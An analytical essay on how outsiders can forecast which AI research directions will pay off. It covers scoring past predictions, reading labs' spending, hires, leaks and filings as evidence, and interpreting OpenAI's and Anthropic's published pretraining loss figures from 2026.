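In the summer of 2025, a forecaster writing as Testingthewaters predicted a breakthrough from online in-sequence learning, in which a model keeps adjusting its own weights as it reads. An ordinary language model stops learning when training ends and can use only a limited amount of recent text, called its context. Testingthewaters put the probability at about 75 per cent that, before 1 February 2026, this line of research would produce a small model at the level of GPT-4 with "effectively no 'context limit'".

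The question was still open when jessicata listed it. Testingthewaters then cited several new papers as signs of progress. One was on test-time training, a method that updates the model while it is in use, and testingthewaters called it "probably closest to the prediction". But the forecaster was unsure whether it would work at GPT-4's level. No publicly known model met the description by the deadline, so the forecast appears to have failed.

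The forecast was demanding because the model had to be small, match GPT-4, learn continually without a context limit, and arrive within six months. If those four conditions were independent, each would need a probability of about 93 per cent for the chance of meeting them all to reach 75 per cent. They probably weren't independent, since a team that solved the learning problem might well have met the other conditions too, but the first demonstration of a method rarely competes with a finished product. The earlier estimate that one idea in ten succeeds also implied a much lower probability for a method that existed mainly in research papers.

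The Brier score, a common measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. This forecast scores 0.56, while a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. If the event had happened, the original forecast would have scored 0.06.

That doesn't make Testingthewaters a bad forecaster, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is wrong about a quarter of the time when they give an event a 75 per cent chance. Distinguishing someone who is right three times in four from someone who is right half the time would take about 30 such forecasts, or 15 years at one forecast every six months.

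### Why nobody has a good track record to consult

Most predictions are never scored. jessicata judged 11 predictions about AI in 2025, of which one was correct, one was partly correct and nine were false or mostly false. Eight of those nine overestimated what would happen. jessicata notes that the sample isn't fair, because people who make bold predictions about the next year tend to expect a lot to happen. Only one of the 11 included a numerical probability. It gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which did not happen.

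Only one prediction was clearly a bet on a change of method. In October 2024, Jack Gallagher bet that "we mostly don't use Adam anymore" within a year, because he saw so many promising rivals to the Adam family of optimizers, which includes AdamW. Muon, a rival optimizer, did become popular, so jessicata scored the prediction as partly correct, and Gallagher found the result "more mixed than I expected". This kind of bet was sensible because it didn't depend on picking the right rival. But "mostly" could refer to the share of labs, training runs or compute, and the result could depend on which measure is used.

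Such disputes are common. When an AI company's chief executive predicted that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code, jessicata and a commenter disagreed about whether to measure that share by counting lines. jessicata also gave a date of 2035 to a forecast about the decade after transformative AI arrives, whenever that is, and replaced the entry after a reader objected. A forecaster can avoid most of these disputes by naming the measure, the threshold, the deadline and the person who will decide the outcome.

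Even a clearly worded forecast can't be checked if nobody tries the idea. If a lab drops a direction because its researchers expect it to fail, their judgement is never tested, and they may hold it for years. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by paying people to carry out randomly assigned ideas. They paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or roughly $2,700 an idea, excluding computing and reviews. The cost was low because the ideas needed no large training runs. One full-scale run at Magic costs about $4 million, and a fair test of a new pretraining method may need several.

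A lab could learn something about how well its researchers judge ideas by asking them, before every small experiment, how likely it is to succeed, and by running a few of the ideas they rate lowest. Within a year it might have hundreds of forecasts with known outcomes, enough to find out whose judgement to trust on which kinds of ideas. Most of these forecasts would still concern small improvements. New paradigms appear every few years at best, so nobody is likely to see enough of them to build a track record of predicting them.

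## What do a lab's actions reveal about its confidence?

Labs rarely tell outsiders what they expect from a research direction, but they act on their expectations. They buy chips, hire specialists, file documents with regulators and stop publishing on certain subjects. Any of these actions can be a sign that a method is working inside the lab, but each can also have other causes.

### Updating on a signal

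Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance that a lab has strong unpublished results from a new method, and then learns that the lab has sharply increased its spending on that method. Labs with strong results might do this 60 per cent of the time, and labs without them 20 per cent of the time. The signal is then three times as probable if the results are strong, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

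new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, or a 25 per cent chance. Counting labs gives the same answer. Out of 100 labs in this position, 10 have strong results, and 6 of those raise their spending. Of the other 90, 18 also raise theirs. So 6 of the 24 labs that raise their spending, or 25 per cent, have strong results.

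The absence of a signal is also evidence. If the lab had not raised its spending, the chance of strong results would have fallen from 10 to about 5 per cent.

A spending increase is weaker evidence of strong results when labs without them also have reasons to spend more. If fear of a rival leads 40 per cent of those labs to raise their spending, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.5, and the probability that a lab raising its spending has strong results drops to 14 per cent.

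A forecaster should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose two newspapers report the increase, both relying on the same employee. The second report would have appeared whether or not the results were strong, so the chance stays at 25 per cent. Multiplying by 3 again would wrongly raise it to 50 per cent. Signals can also partly overlap. A lab that has decided to spend heavily on a method will usually hire people who know it. If it does so 90 per cent of the time with strong results and 75 per cent without them, the hire has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 for someone who already knows about the spending, and raises the chance from 25 to 29 per cent.

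### Confident and wrong

Strong results inside a lab don't guarantee a large gain, because small experiments can mislead and some faults appear only at full scale. Suppose that methods with strong internal results deliver a large gain half the time, and other methods 5 per cent of the time. If a lab's actions raise the chance that a method has strong internal results from 10 to 25 per cent, the chance of a large gain rises from 9.5 to about 16 per cent, which is a factor of 1.7 rather than 2.5.

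GPT-4.5 was an expensive example of misplaced confidence. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training the model cost slightly less than the roughly $500 million that xAI spent on Grok 4, and that OpenAI probably hoped to call it GPT-5. The model disappointed many people when it came out in February 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the news site Transformer that he thinks OpenAI judged it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 but didn't clearly beat the best models from other labs.

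### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Compute is the signal that requires a lab to give up the most, since chips used for one method can't be used for another at the same time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Every earlier GPT model had used more than the one before, typically about 100 times more for each whole-number generation. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the change seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead.

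Epoch AI gives a different explanation. Until 2024, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training (RL and everything else after pretraining). The methods behind reasoning models then let labs cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a lab that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match the result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

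That explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch says post-training needs a lot of good data and many experiments, which take longer on a larger model. OpenAI was also short of time, because Anthropic's models were better at coding and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023.

Chips were scarce too. OpenAI had an estimated total of about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 (You). A pretraining run of 10^27 operations, the size needed to continue the old trend, would have occupied around half of them for three months, while the company also needed GPUs to serve customers and run experiments.

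Meanwhile, OpenAI's total spending on research compute was growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. An outsider who looked only at the final training run would have thought the company was losing faith in compute, even though its whole budget suggested growing confidence.

The choice revealed only where OpenAI believed the next dollar would do the most good. Post-training was still a small part of the budget, so increasing it several times over cost little. A lab can move money to a new method for that reason and still expect the old one to go further in the end. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" and would return once the easy gains from reasoning ran out. In September 2025 Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's pretraining improved again from GPT-5.3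 on, which fits that prediction but doesn't prove it, since better data or algorithms can also lower the loss.

Large chip purchases reveal even less about particular methods. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $895.4 billion. A company signs such contracts only if it expects enormous demand for AI, but it can use the same chips for pretraining, RL or serving customers.

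### Training environments, hires and acquisitions

An RL environment, a set of tasks with a way of grading attempts, has few uses outside RL. Spending on environments therefore points to a research direction more clearly than spending on chips does. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic's models began to improve faster late that year, which nostalgebraist attributes to the company scaling up RL. If that is right, The Information's readers had a few months' warning of the faster improvement.

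They couldn't have been sure, though. Anthropic was behind OpenAI in RL and might have spent the money to catch up, whatever its own experiments showed. The spending could also have been a hedge, since a billion dollars is only about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's later compute commitments.

Hires can reveal what a lab intends before it has any results. In July 2023 Noam Brown, known for AI systems that play poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy, announced that he was joining OpenAI to make the methods behind them "truly general". He said success might one day bring language models 1,000 times better than GPT-4. Brown named the direction 14 months before o1, but he had only just arrived, so his announcement was no evidence of how well the work was going.

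An acquisition or a burst of hiring can also mean that a lab's approach is failing. In June 2025, two months after the first Llama 4 models disappointed many users, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new superintelligence group. It then offered researchers at rival labs exceptionally large pay packages. This was strong evidence that Meta wanted to catch up, but only weak evidence that it had found a promising method.

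### Money for other approaches

Some researchers leave a lab because they believe in a direction it won't back. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His company, AMI Labs, builds world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change rather than which word comes next. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), Dina reports from a July conference that LeCun calls large language models a dead end.

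Investors have backed other alternatives too. Odyssey, another world-model company, raised $310 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). Former Google DeepMind researchers were in talks in September to raise up to $700 million for a third, Emulate (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). Flapping Airplanes, which wants to train AI with less data and compute, raised $1 billion in October at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Jeff Bezos's company Prometheus, which is developing AI for engineering and industry, raised the most, $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion (Soumillon, 2026, *Prometheus lève 12 milliards de dollars pour l'IA physique*).

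These sums don't necessarily show confidence, because an investor can make such a bet while expecting to lose. If success would make Flapping Airplanes worth $300 billion (a hypothetical figure), a 2 per cent chance of success would justify a $6 billion valuation, before allowing for risk and the shares issued later. Investors may also be hedging against language models stalling, or following one another. Index Ventures co-led the Flapping Airplanes round and was also due to co-lead Emulate's, so the two deals are not independent judgements.

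LeCun has staked his reputation and career on world models, which shows that he is confident in them. But he has been confident and wrong before. In 2022 he said that no text would teach a language model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could explain it the next year. That mistake was about the limits of language models, and world models could still succeed. Tech Times reports that new papers from researchers close to LeCun support the training target he favours but find that current models are still brittle.

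### When a lab stops publishing

A lab that stops publishing on a method may be protecting a discovery, or it may be keeping all its methods secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Because it withheld all of these, outsiders couldn't infer which mattered most. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategic. Under such a rule, a paper may be missing only because six months haven't passed.

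A lab's silence is more informative when a team stops publishing on a subject it used to cover regularly but continues to publish on others. The team may be withholding promising results, or it may have abandoned the subject. Hiring can help distinguish these explanations, because a lab that has given up on a direction has no reason to recruit more specialists in it.

### What Anthropic told investors

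Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus, so a false statement there is legally riskier than one in an interview. But investors can also sue over an omitted risk, so the company's lawyers have a reason to mention dangers it thinks unlikely.

One paragraph of the filing concerns the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. The company can meet it by observing that AI has helped to double the pace of progress, or by expecting that it will. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows how Anthropic's wording changed:

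| Date of filing | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might fail to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected progress and not on what current models had shown |

A day before the last of these filings, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future progress.

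A small shift in the evidence may explain what looks like a dramatic change. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the company's private figures that it was 1.97, close enough to two that a small revision could put it over the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic hadn't crossed that threshold by mid-July.

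Anthropic had a good reason to rely on expectations, because by the time benchmark results show faster progress, the research behind it is already months old. But the material Anthropic removed from METR's public assessment included its forecasts for future models, and it didn't tell investors which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expects rapid progress, but it provides very little evidence about which research direction will produce it.

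The prospectus does describe one bet. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the core of Anthropic's business plan as using AI to improve AI, which the company says it must do to avoid losing to its rivals. A company would write this if it were confident in the method, but also if it feared its competitors.

### Stated forecasts and what became of them

Executives' public statements take little effort to make and help a company raise money, recruit staff and influence governments. Some executives, however, have given dates for their predictions.

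| Statement | Made in | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Dario Amodei: AI will write 90 per cent of code by September 2025 | March 2025 | Missed, in Redwood Research's judgement |
| Anthropic: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 | Still open |
| OpenAI's Sam Altman: an "intern-level" AI research assistant is plausible by September 2026 | October 2025 | Reached, by OpenAI's own measurements |
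| OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki: "extremely significant improvements in the medium term" | April 2026 | Pretraining loss fell sharply |

Anthropic uses "powerful AI" to mean systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, gave such systems about a 6 per cent chance of arriving by early 2027. Some of Anthropic's statements use "we expect" and others only "could", and the essay assumes that the company meant about 50 per cent. According to the essay, Anthropic's prediction implies that AI would usually complete a day's engineering work inside the company by March 2026, and many months' work by September.

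At first, progress was close to that schedule. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Redwood Research halves METR's figures to estimate performance on a company's internal work, which gives 6 hours, nearly a working day. The trend that Redwood considered more realistic did not reach 16 hours on METR's tasks until the end of the year.

By September the schedule had slipped. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a system for well-defined tasks of up to a few days, not many months. Anthropic wrote in November that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its research staff. Meeting Anthropic's forecast would now require a very large advance within a few months. But Redwood's 6 per cent estimate rested partly on a trend that proved too slow, so Redwood also underestimated how fast progress would be in early 2026.

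Some outsiders have tried to infer a company's true expectations from its business plans. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* found it odd that Anthropic expected powerful AI by 2027 but projected revenue of only $34.5 billion for that year. The projection turned out to be a poor guide because it was too low. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

OpenAI's success with the research assistant is hard to interpret because the company chose the goal, defined it and judged the result. Altman had called the goal plausible rather than likely. He also described it as central to OpenAI's research programme, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). A company can work towards its own goal and adjust the definition, which makes the goal easier to meet than a forecast about the outside world.

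Pachocki's April 2026 remark held up better. At the release of GPT-5.5, he told reporters that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow" and would speed up (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*). GPT-5.5 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4.5. By November, OpenAI had models with a loss below 0.8, an improvement that would have taken more than three years at the pace of 2022 to 2025. At the time, outsiders couldn't tell his statement from ordinary promotion. Even if they had believed him, it wouldn't have helped them choose between research directions, because he named no method, measure or date.

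In November Pachocki wrote that OpenAI "could conceivably" see an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. This names a direction and a date, but no outcome could prove it wrong, because "conceivably" fits any probability above zero. He was also arguing for common limits on AI development, and the prospect of very rapid progress strengthens that argument.

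Pachocki gave away more by publishing the loss figures than by making the remark, since he acknowledges that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He also made a firmer prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and says that a model at about 0.76 had already begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At the 2026 pace, going from 0.76 to that range would take five or six months. Outsiders could soon check the prediction if OpenAI keeps publishing its loss figures, though they would first have to agree on what counts as transformative.

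### Leaks about Q* and Strawberry

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Reuters reported that staff researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery. Some at the company thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough on the way to AGI. The system reportedly solved math problems at the level of schoolchildren, but Reuters could not verify its abilities. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry, which involved a special kind of post-training. OpenAI released o1 two months later.

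In hindsight, the leaks pointed to the right direction ten months early, but a forecaster at the time had reasons to be careful. The first report came from anonymous sources during a fight over who should run the company, when people on either side had an interest in making the stakes sound high. Strawberry was also a new name for Q*, so the two reports concerned one project. The second report was still useful because it showed that OpenAI had kept working on the project for eight more months, which it probably wouldn't have done if the early results hadn't held up. Neither report indicated how large the gain would be.

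People remember the Q* leak because o1 followed it. In October 2023 The Information reported that OpenAI had dropped Arrakis, a model meant to run more cheaply than GPT-4, because it didn't work as well as hoped. Anyone who had heard about Arrakis earlier might have mistaken it for the next advance. To estimate how well leaks predict advances, a forecaster would need a list of all the projects that leaked, including those that failed.

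Leaks about specific technical problems may be more useful. In December 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI was developing a model called Garlic and had fixed problems in its pretraining. OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply about two months later. Rivalry could explain the story's timing, since Google had just overtaken OpenAI on several benchmarks and good news would have reassured investors. But the report made a specific claim about pretraining, and the published losses later supported it.

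### Should outsiders defer to insiders?

*Is AI progress slowing down?* (Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, December 2024) argues that forecasters should not rely on what AI company leaders say about scaling. Until that autumn, these leaders had said that larger models would keep bringing gains for years. Many changed their minds within weeks of reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into trouble with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, a leading advocate of scaling, said that the age of scaling had ended and an age of discovery had begun. At OpenAI he had needed to raise money for larger models, but by 2024 he was running a start-up with far less capital, which had to persuade investors that size wasn't everything.

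They accept that insiders see unreleased models, but think this gives an advantage of "at most a few months", which hardly matters in a three-year forecast. Universities also have plenty of technical experts, and the future of AI depends partly on business and social conditions that engineers have no special knowledge of. The whistleblowers who came forward at AI companies turned out to be relying mostly on the same speculation as everyone else.

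Narayanan and colleagues' own essay shows how much an outsider can work out from public information. They wrote that it was too early to declare the end of model scaling, and that gains from reasoning would be uneven, with the largest in areas such as coding and mathematics. Both judgements have held up. They also noted that, as far as they knew, reasoning models had not yet had RL training with tools such as web search, and suggested that such training might bring significant new abilities.

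The case for listening to insiders is stronger for forecasts of the next large gain than for forecasts of the next three years. OpenAI's staff knew about Q* at least ten months before outsiders could use o1. That lead is longer than "a few months" and long enough to matter to a rival choosing what to work on. Pachocki's remark in April 2026 also makes more sense if he had seen early results from the models that followed.

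In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) changed his forecast partly because of data from inside the companies. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in November he expected it by 2030. His reasons include METR's findings at Anthropic and the company's statement that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. He also cites progress in mathematics, which is publicly visible.

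People can accept what insiders report and still reject their conclusions. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) says he was often surprised that leading researchers in industry expected AI to be better than them at their jobs within a few years. He attributes this to the enormous improvements they see in the engineering work models can do. He agrees that models will become superhuman at some of that work, but thinks this will make experiments easier without making the resulting models very different in kind. If he is right, insiders know more than outsiders about what AI can already do in the lab, but are no better at judging which research direction the extra experiments will favour.

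## How far does missing internal information limit an outside forecast?

The late-2024 debate over pretraining is a good test of how much inside information helps a forecaster. People inside and outside the labs disagreed about whether pretraining had stopped delivering gains. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements that they had kept private during the debate.

### The plateau of 2024

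In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The investor Marc Andreessen said that the leading models seemed to be converging on the same ceiling. Altman disagreed and wrote, "there is no wall", but some other insiders made comments similar to Andreessen's. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the low-hanging fruit is gone". Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that May, told a conference in December that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

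Outsiders could not check who was right. The figures that would have helped appeared on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured each model's loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The table combines values that overfeed.news quotes from his article with those given earlier.

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss |
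|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4's |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | close to GPT-4.5's |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | not given | about 0.76 |

Both sides can find support in these figures. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so anyone who said in December 2024 that the company's pretraining had stalled would have looked right for another year. The loss then dropped well below OpenAI's previous low. Raschka, who says he argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was boring but not plateauing, takes the figures as confirmation.

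Orion was also an odd choice of evidence that pretraining had stopped working. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5, which had a clearly lower loss than any earlier model in the table. Measured by loss, pretraining had just produced OpenAI's only clear improvement in almost three years. The reports that Orion was disappointing were about its usefulness relative to its cost and people's hopes for it.

### How large was the surprise?

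Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold speed-up, from 0.022 to 0.156 a year, by fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026 and leaving out an unreleased internal model. Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the trend give speed-ups of four to ten times.

The ratio is unstable partly because the earlier pace was so uneven. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly at all for most of the next three years. The average rate of 0.022 a year describes neither period well. Starting the count at GPT-4 would give a slower earlier pace and a much larger ratio. The difference between the earlier and later rates, about 0.13 a year, depends less on the starting point.

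That gap is large enough to make a forecast wrong quickly. From February to November 2026, the old pace implies a fall of about 0.02 and the new pace a fall of about 0.12. The difference of about 0.10 is bigger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Outsiders learned about the change nine months after it began. They could still have predicted overall capability almost as well by extending the public trend, since the ECI shows no break in early 2026. But anyone predicting which research direction would supply the next gains lacked the most important fact about pretraining for most of the year.

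### Why one lab's pause was not a ceiling

If pretraining had reached its limit, the loss in these figures would stop falling. OpenAI's loss did appear to level off across 13 models, but those may not be 13 separate attempts to lower it. According to AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, most OpenAI models are modifications of one another, and the company keeps secret which models derive from which. The essay's best guess was that the recent base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining, were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, much of the flat stretch is one pretrained model measured several times. The loss will stay flat while a company releases no new base model, even if a better one is possible.

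OpenAI tried to train better pretrained models during that time and reportedly failed. The failed runs are some evidence of a ceiling, but bugs, unstable training or poor data could also explain them. Comparing OpenAI with another lab can help distinguish these explanations, because a limit on pretraining should stop every lab at around the same time, while an engineering problem at OpenAI should not affect the others.

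Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat, so the plateau was mostly specific to OpenAI. In 2024 or 2025, no outsider could have established this from published figures. Kaplan published Anthropic's record on 4 December 2026, "responding in kind" to Pachocki, and METR then updated its analysis. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's had already been falling.

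### Would the private figures have been enough?

Suppose a forecaster had obtained OpenAI's losses in early 2025, just after GPT-4.5 came out. Each whole-number generation of GPT had typically used about 100 times the compute of the last, so the forecaster could reasonably have assumed that each half step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, used about ten times as much.

Under the scaling law L(C) = E + K × C^(−α), every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part of the loss above E by the same factor. The three losses, 0.99, 0.91 and 0.876, then give a value for E:

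(0.91 − E) / (0.99 − E) = (0.876 − E) / (0.91 − E)

The solution is E ≈ 0.85. The part of the loss above E shrinks from 0.139 to 0.059 to 0.025, and another tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by only 0.014. A forecaster with real internal data and a standard formula would therefore have concluded that pretraining had little left to gain. OpenAI has since reached a loss of 0.76, which is below the estimated minimum.

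Three points fix this curve exactly, so the forecaster would have had no data left to check the fit, and the compute figures are guesses. But the main mistake would have been assuming that OpenAI would keep using the same recipe. E is a limit for one combination of method and data, much as the ceilings of RL runs were limits for one recipe.

Even in April 2026, the record of past losses would have been ambiguous. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, released 14 months earlier, so OpenAI had only returned to its previous best. That month, Pachocki said progress was about to speed up. He could have had good reason to say so if he knew why the earlier runs had failed, which fixes had worked in tests, and what the next run was doing. The record contains none of that. The most valuable inside information was probably about causes, which are harder than losses to publish or leak as a number.

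### Four explanations for the fall

A forecaster can know that OpenAI's loss fell faster without knowing why. The pace should drop again if the cause was a one-time repair, but hold or rise if AI systems are speeding up the research.

Patel and Han cite a remark by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that many past improvements in training data look like things automated researchers could find by training small models on different data and comparing the results. If better data is also what lowers the loss of large models, AI agents could plausibly speed up that progress early.

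AI assistance could have contributed to the later part of the decline, but the timing makes it a weak explanation for the start. dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months to show up in results. If so, any AI help behind a change that began in February 2026 would have come from the systems of August to November 2025. OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding tools about tenfold only after July 2026.

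Using more compute lowers the loss, as it did for GPT-4.5, but an outsider can show with rough arithmetic that larger runs can't explain the whole drop from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.76. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, that increase lowered the loss by about 0.034. The later drop is 3.4 times as large. Even if returns did not diminish, OpenAI would have needed more than 2,000 times GPT-4.5's compute to achieve it through larger runs alone, and GPT-4.5 already cost nearly $500 million to train. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better methods or data, unless GPT-4.5 was such a poor run that it is misleading about what compute can do.

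Under the catching-up explanation described earlier, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then applied two years of stored-up ordinary research at once. gw thinks METR made a mistake in leaving this explanation out.

The explanation has a lot in its favour. It fits the timing of the break, and each part of it rests on information that was public or widely believed before OpenAI released the losses. It also explains why the change is clearer at OpenAI than at Anthropic, which had no comparable pause and so had less to store up. But it doesn't rule out that AI helped with the later runs.

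gw's account can be tested, because a backlog runs out. A year at the new pace would take OpenAI from 0.76 to about 0.60, and a year at the old pace to about 0.74. If the loss ends up near the second figure, the backlog explanation will look much better. If it keeps falling as fast through 2027, when OpenAI thinks further pretraining advances are conceivable, something else must be sustaining it.

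*Don't Worry About the Vase* reports that Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

The first involves tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. With GPT-4o, OpenAI switched from a tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one with about 200,000, and it may not have corrected for the change. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose a file contains 300 tokens and a model's average loss on it is 0.90, for a total of 270. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 285 tokens, an equally good model would have an average loss of 0.947. A 5 per cent change in token length therefore changes the loss by about as much as two years of progress at the old pace. An uncorrected switch would hide an improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the plateau look flatter than it was. It couldn't produce the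 fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, to one with shorter tokens.

The small test set is another possible source of error. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data, which could easily shift individual points, but is unlikely to create a steady fall across several models because every model was tested on the same files. If those files happen to be unusually hard to predict, they are hard for all the models, so most of the error cancels when the models are compared.

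The most serious worry is that the test consists of code. Labs now train their models on more code than before, so a model could get better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. Ivanov checked for this in 19 openly released reasoning models. He measured their loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and his results changed little depending on which he used. This is reassuring, but his models don't include OpenAI's leading ones, and the correlation was sometimes weaker for individual datasets like the one OpenAI used.

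*Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts that the curve is an artefact. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, on different data, which is another reason to doubt it. Measurement error may have exaggerated the break at OpenAI, but it probably didn't create it.

### What labs could publish

METR's analysis discusses what further data would help to interpret the change, and Cotra has said she hopes other companies will publish their losses as OpenAI did. Raschka wants to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Each of the explanations would be easier to judge with one or two more figures:

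| What a lab could publish | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Training compute for each base model | How much of the fall came from larger runs |
| Which models share a base | How many separate attempts the record contains |
| When each major improvement first worked in small tests | Whether the gains were stored up or new |
| Loss per character on several kinds of text | Whether tokenizers or a code-heavy test distort the trend |
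| How much research AI systems did, month by month | Whether AI help came early enough to matter |

The information in the third row would best distinguish gw's explanation from AI-assisted research, but labs also have the most reason to keep it secret, because a dated list of what worked would help competitors decide what to try.

A forecaster who sees only voluntary disclosures will tend to hear about a research direction when it is going well. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses when the curve was steep, as part of an argument for common limits on AI development, but OpenAI released no such record in 2025, when the curve was flat. This bias can arise without any intent to make the company look good, and Pachocki may have had none, since publishing also helped OpenAI's competitors.

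### Two labs, two scales

Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses can't be compared to see which lab is ahead, because the labs tested on different text and some text is harder to predict. Many tokens in code, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, are easy to predict from the ones before them, so a model can have a low loss on code and a much higher one on a novel. The labs' tokenizers also differ, which further affects the losses.

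Slopes aren't directly comparable either. Progress will lower the average loss only slightly on a test made up mainly of easy tokens that every model already predicts well, but the same progress might lower the loss on a harder text much more. The safest comparison is between a lab's present and past pace on its own test. Even then, OpenAI's long pause makes its speed-up look larger than Anthropic's.

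Don't Worry About the Vase argues that labs should publish their loss curves even if the curves can't be compared across labs, because the change in loss within one family of models matters most at first. That is right for forecasting a research direction. Two curves that couldn't be compared with each other were enough to show that one lab's plateau wasn't general.

### When outsiders get the compute wrong

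Kaplan also says in his article that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates of their training compute, which outsiders often use, had typically been too high.

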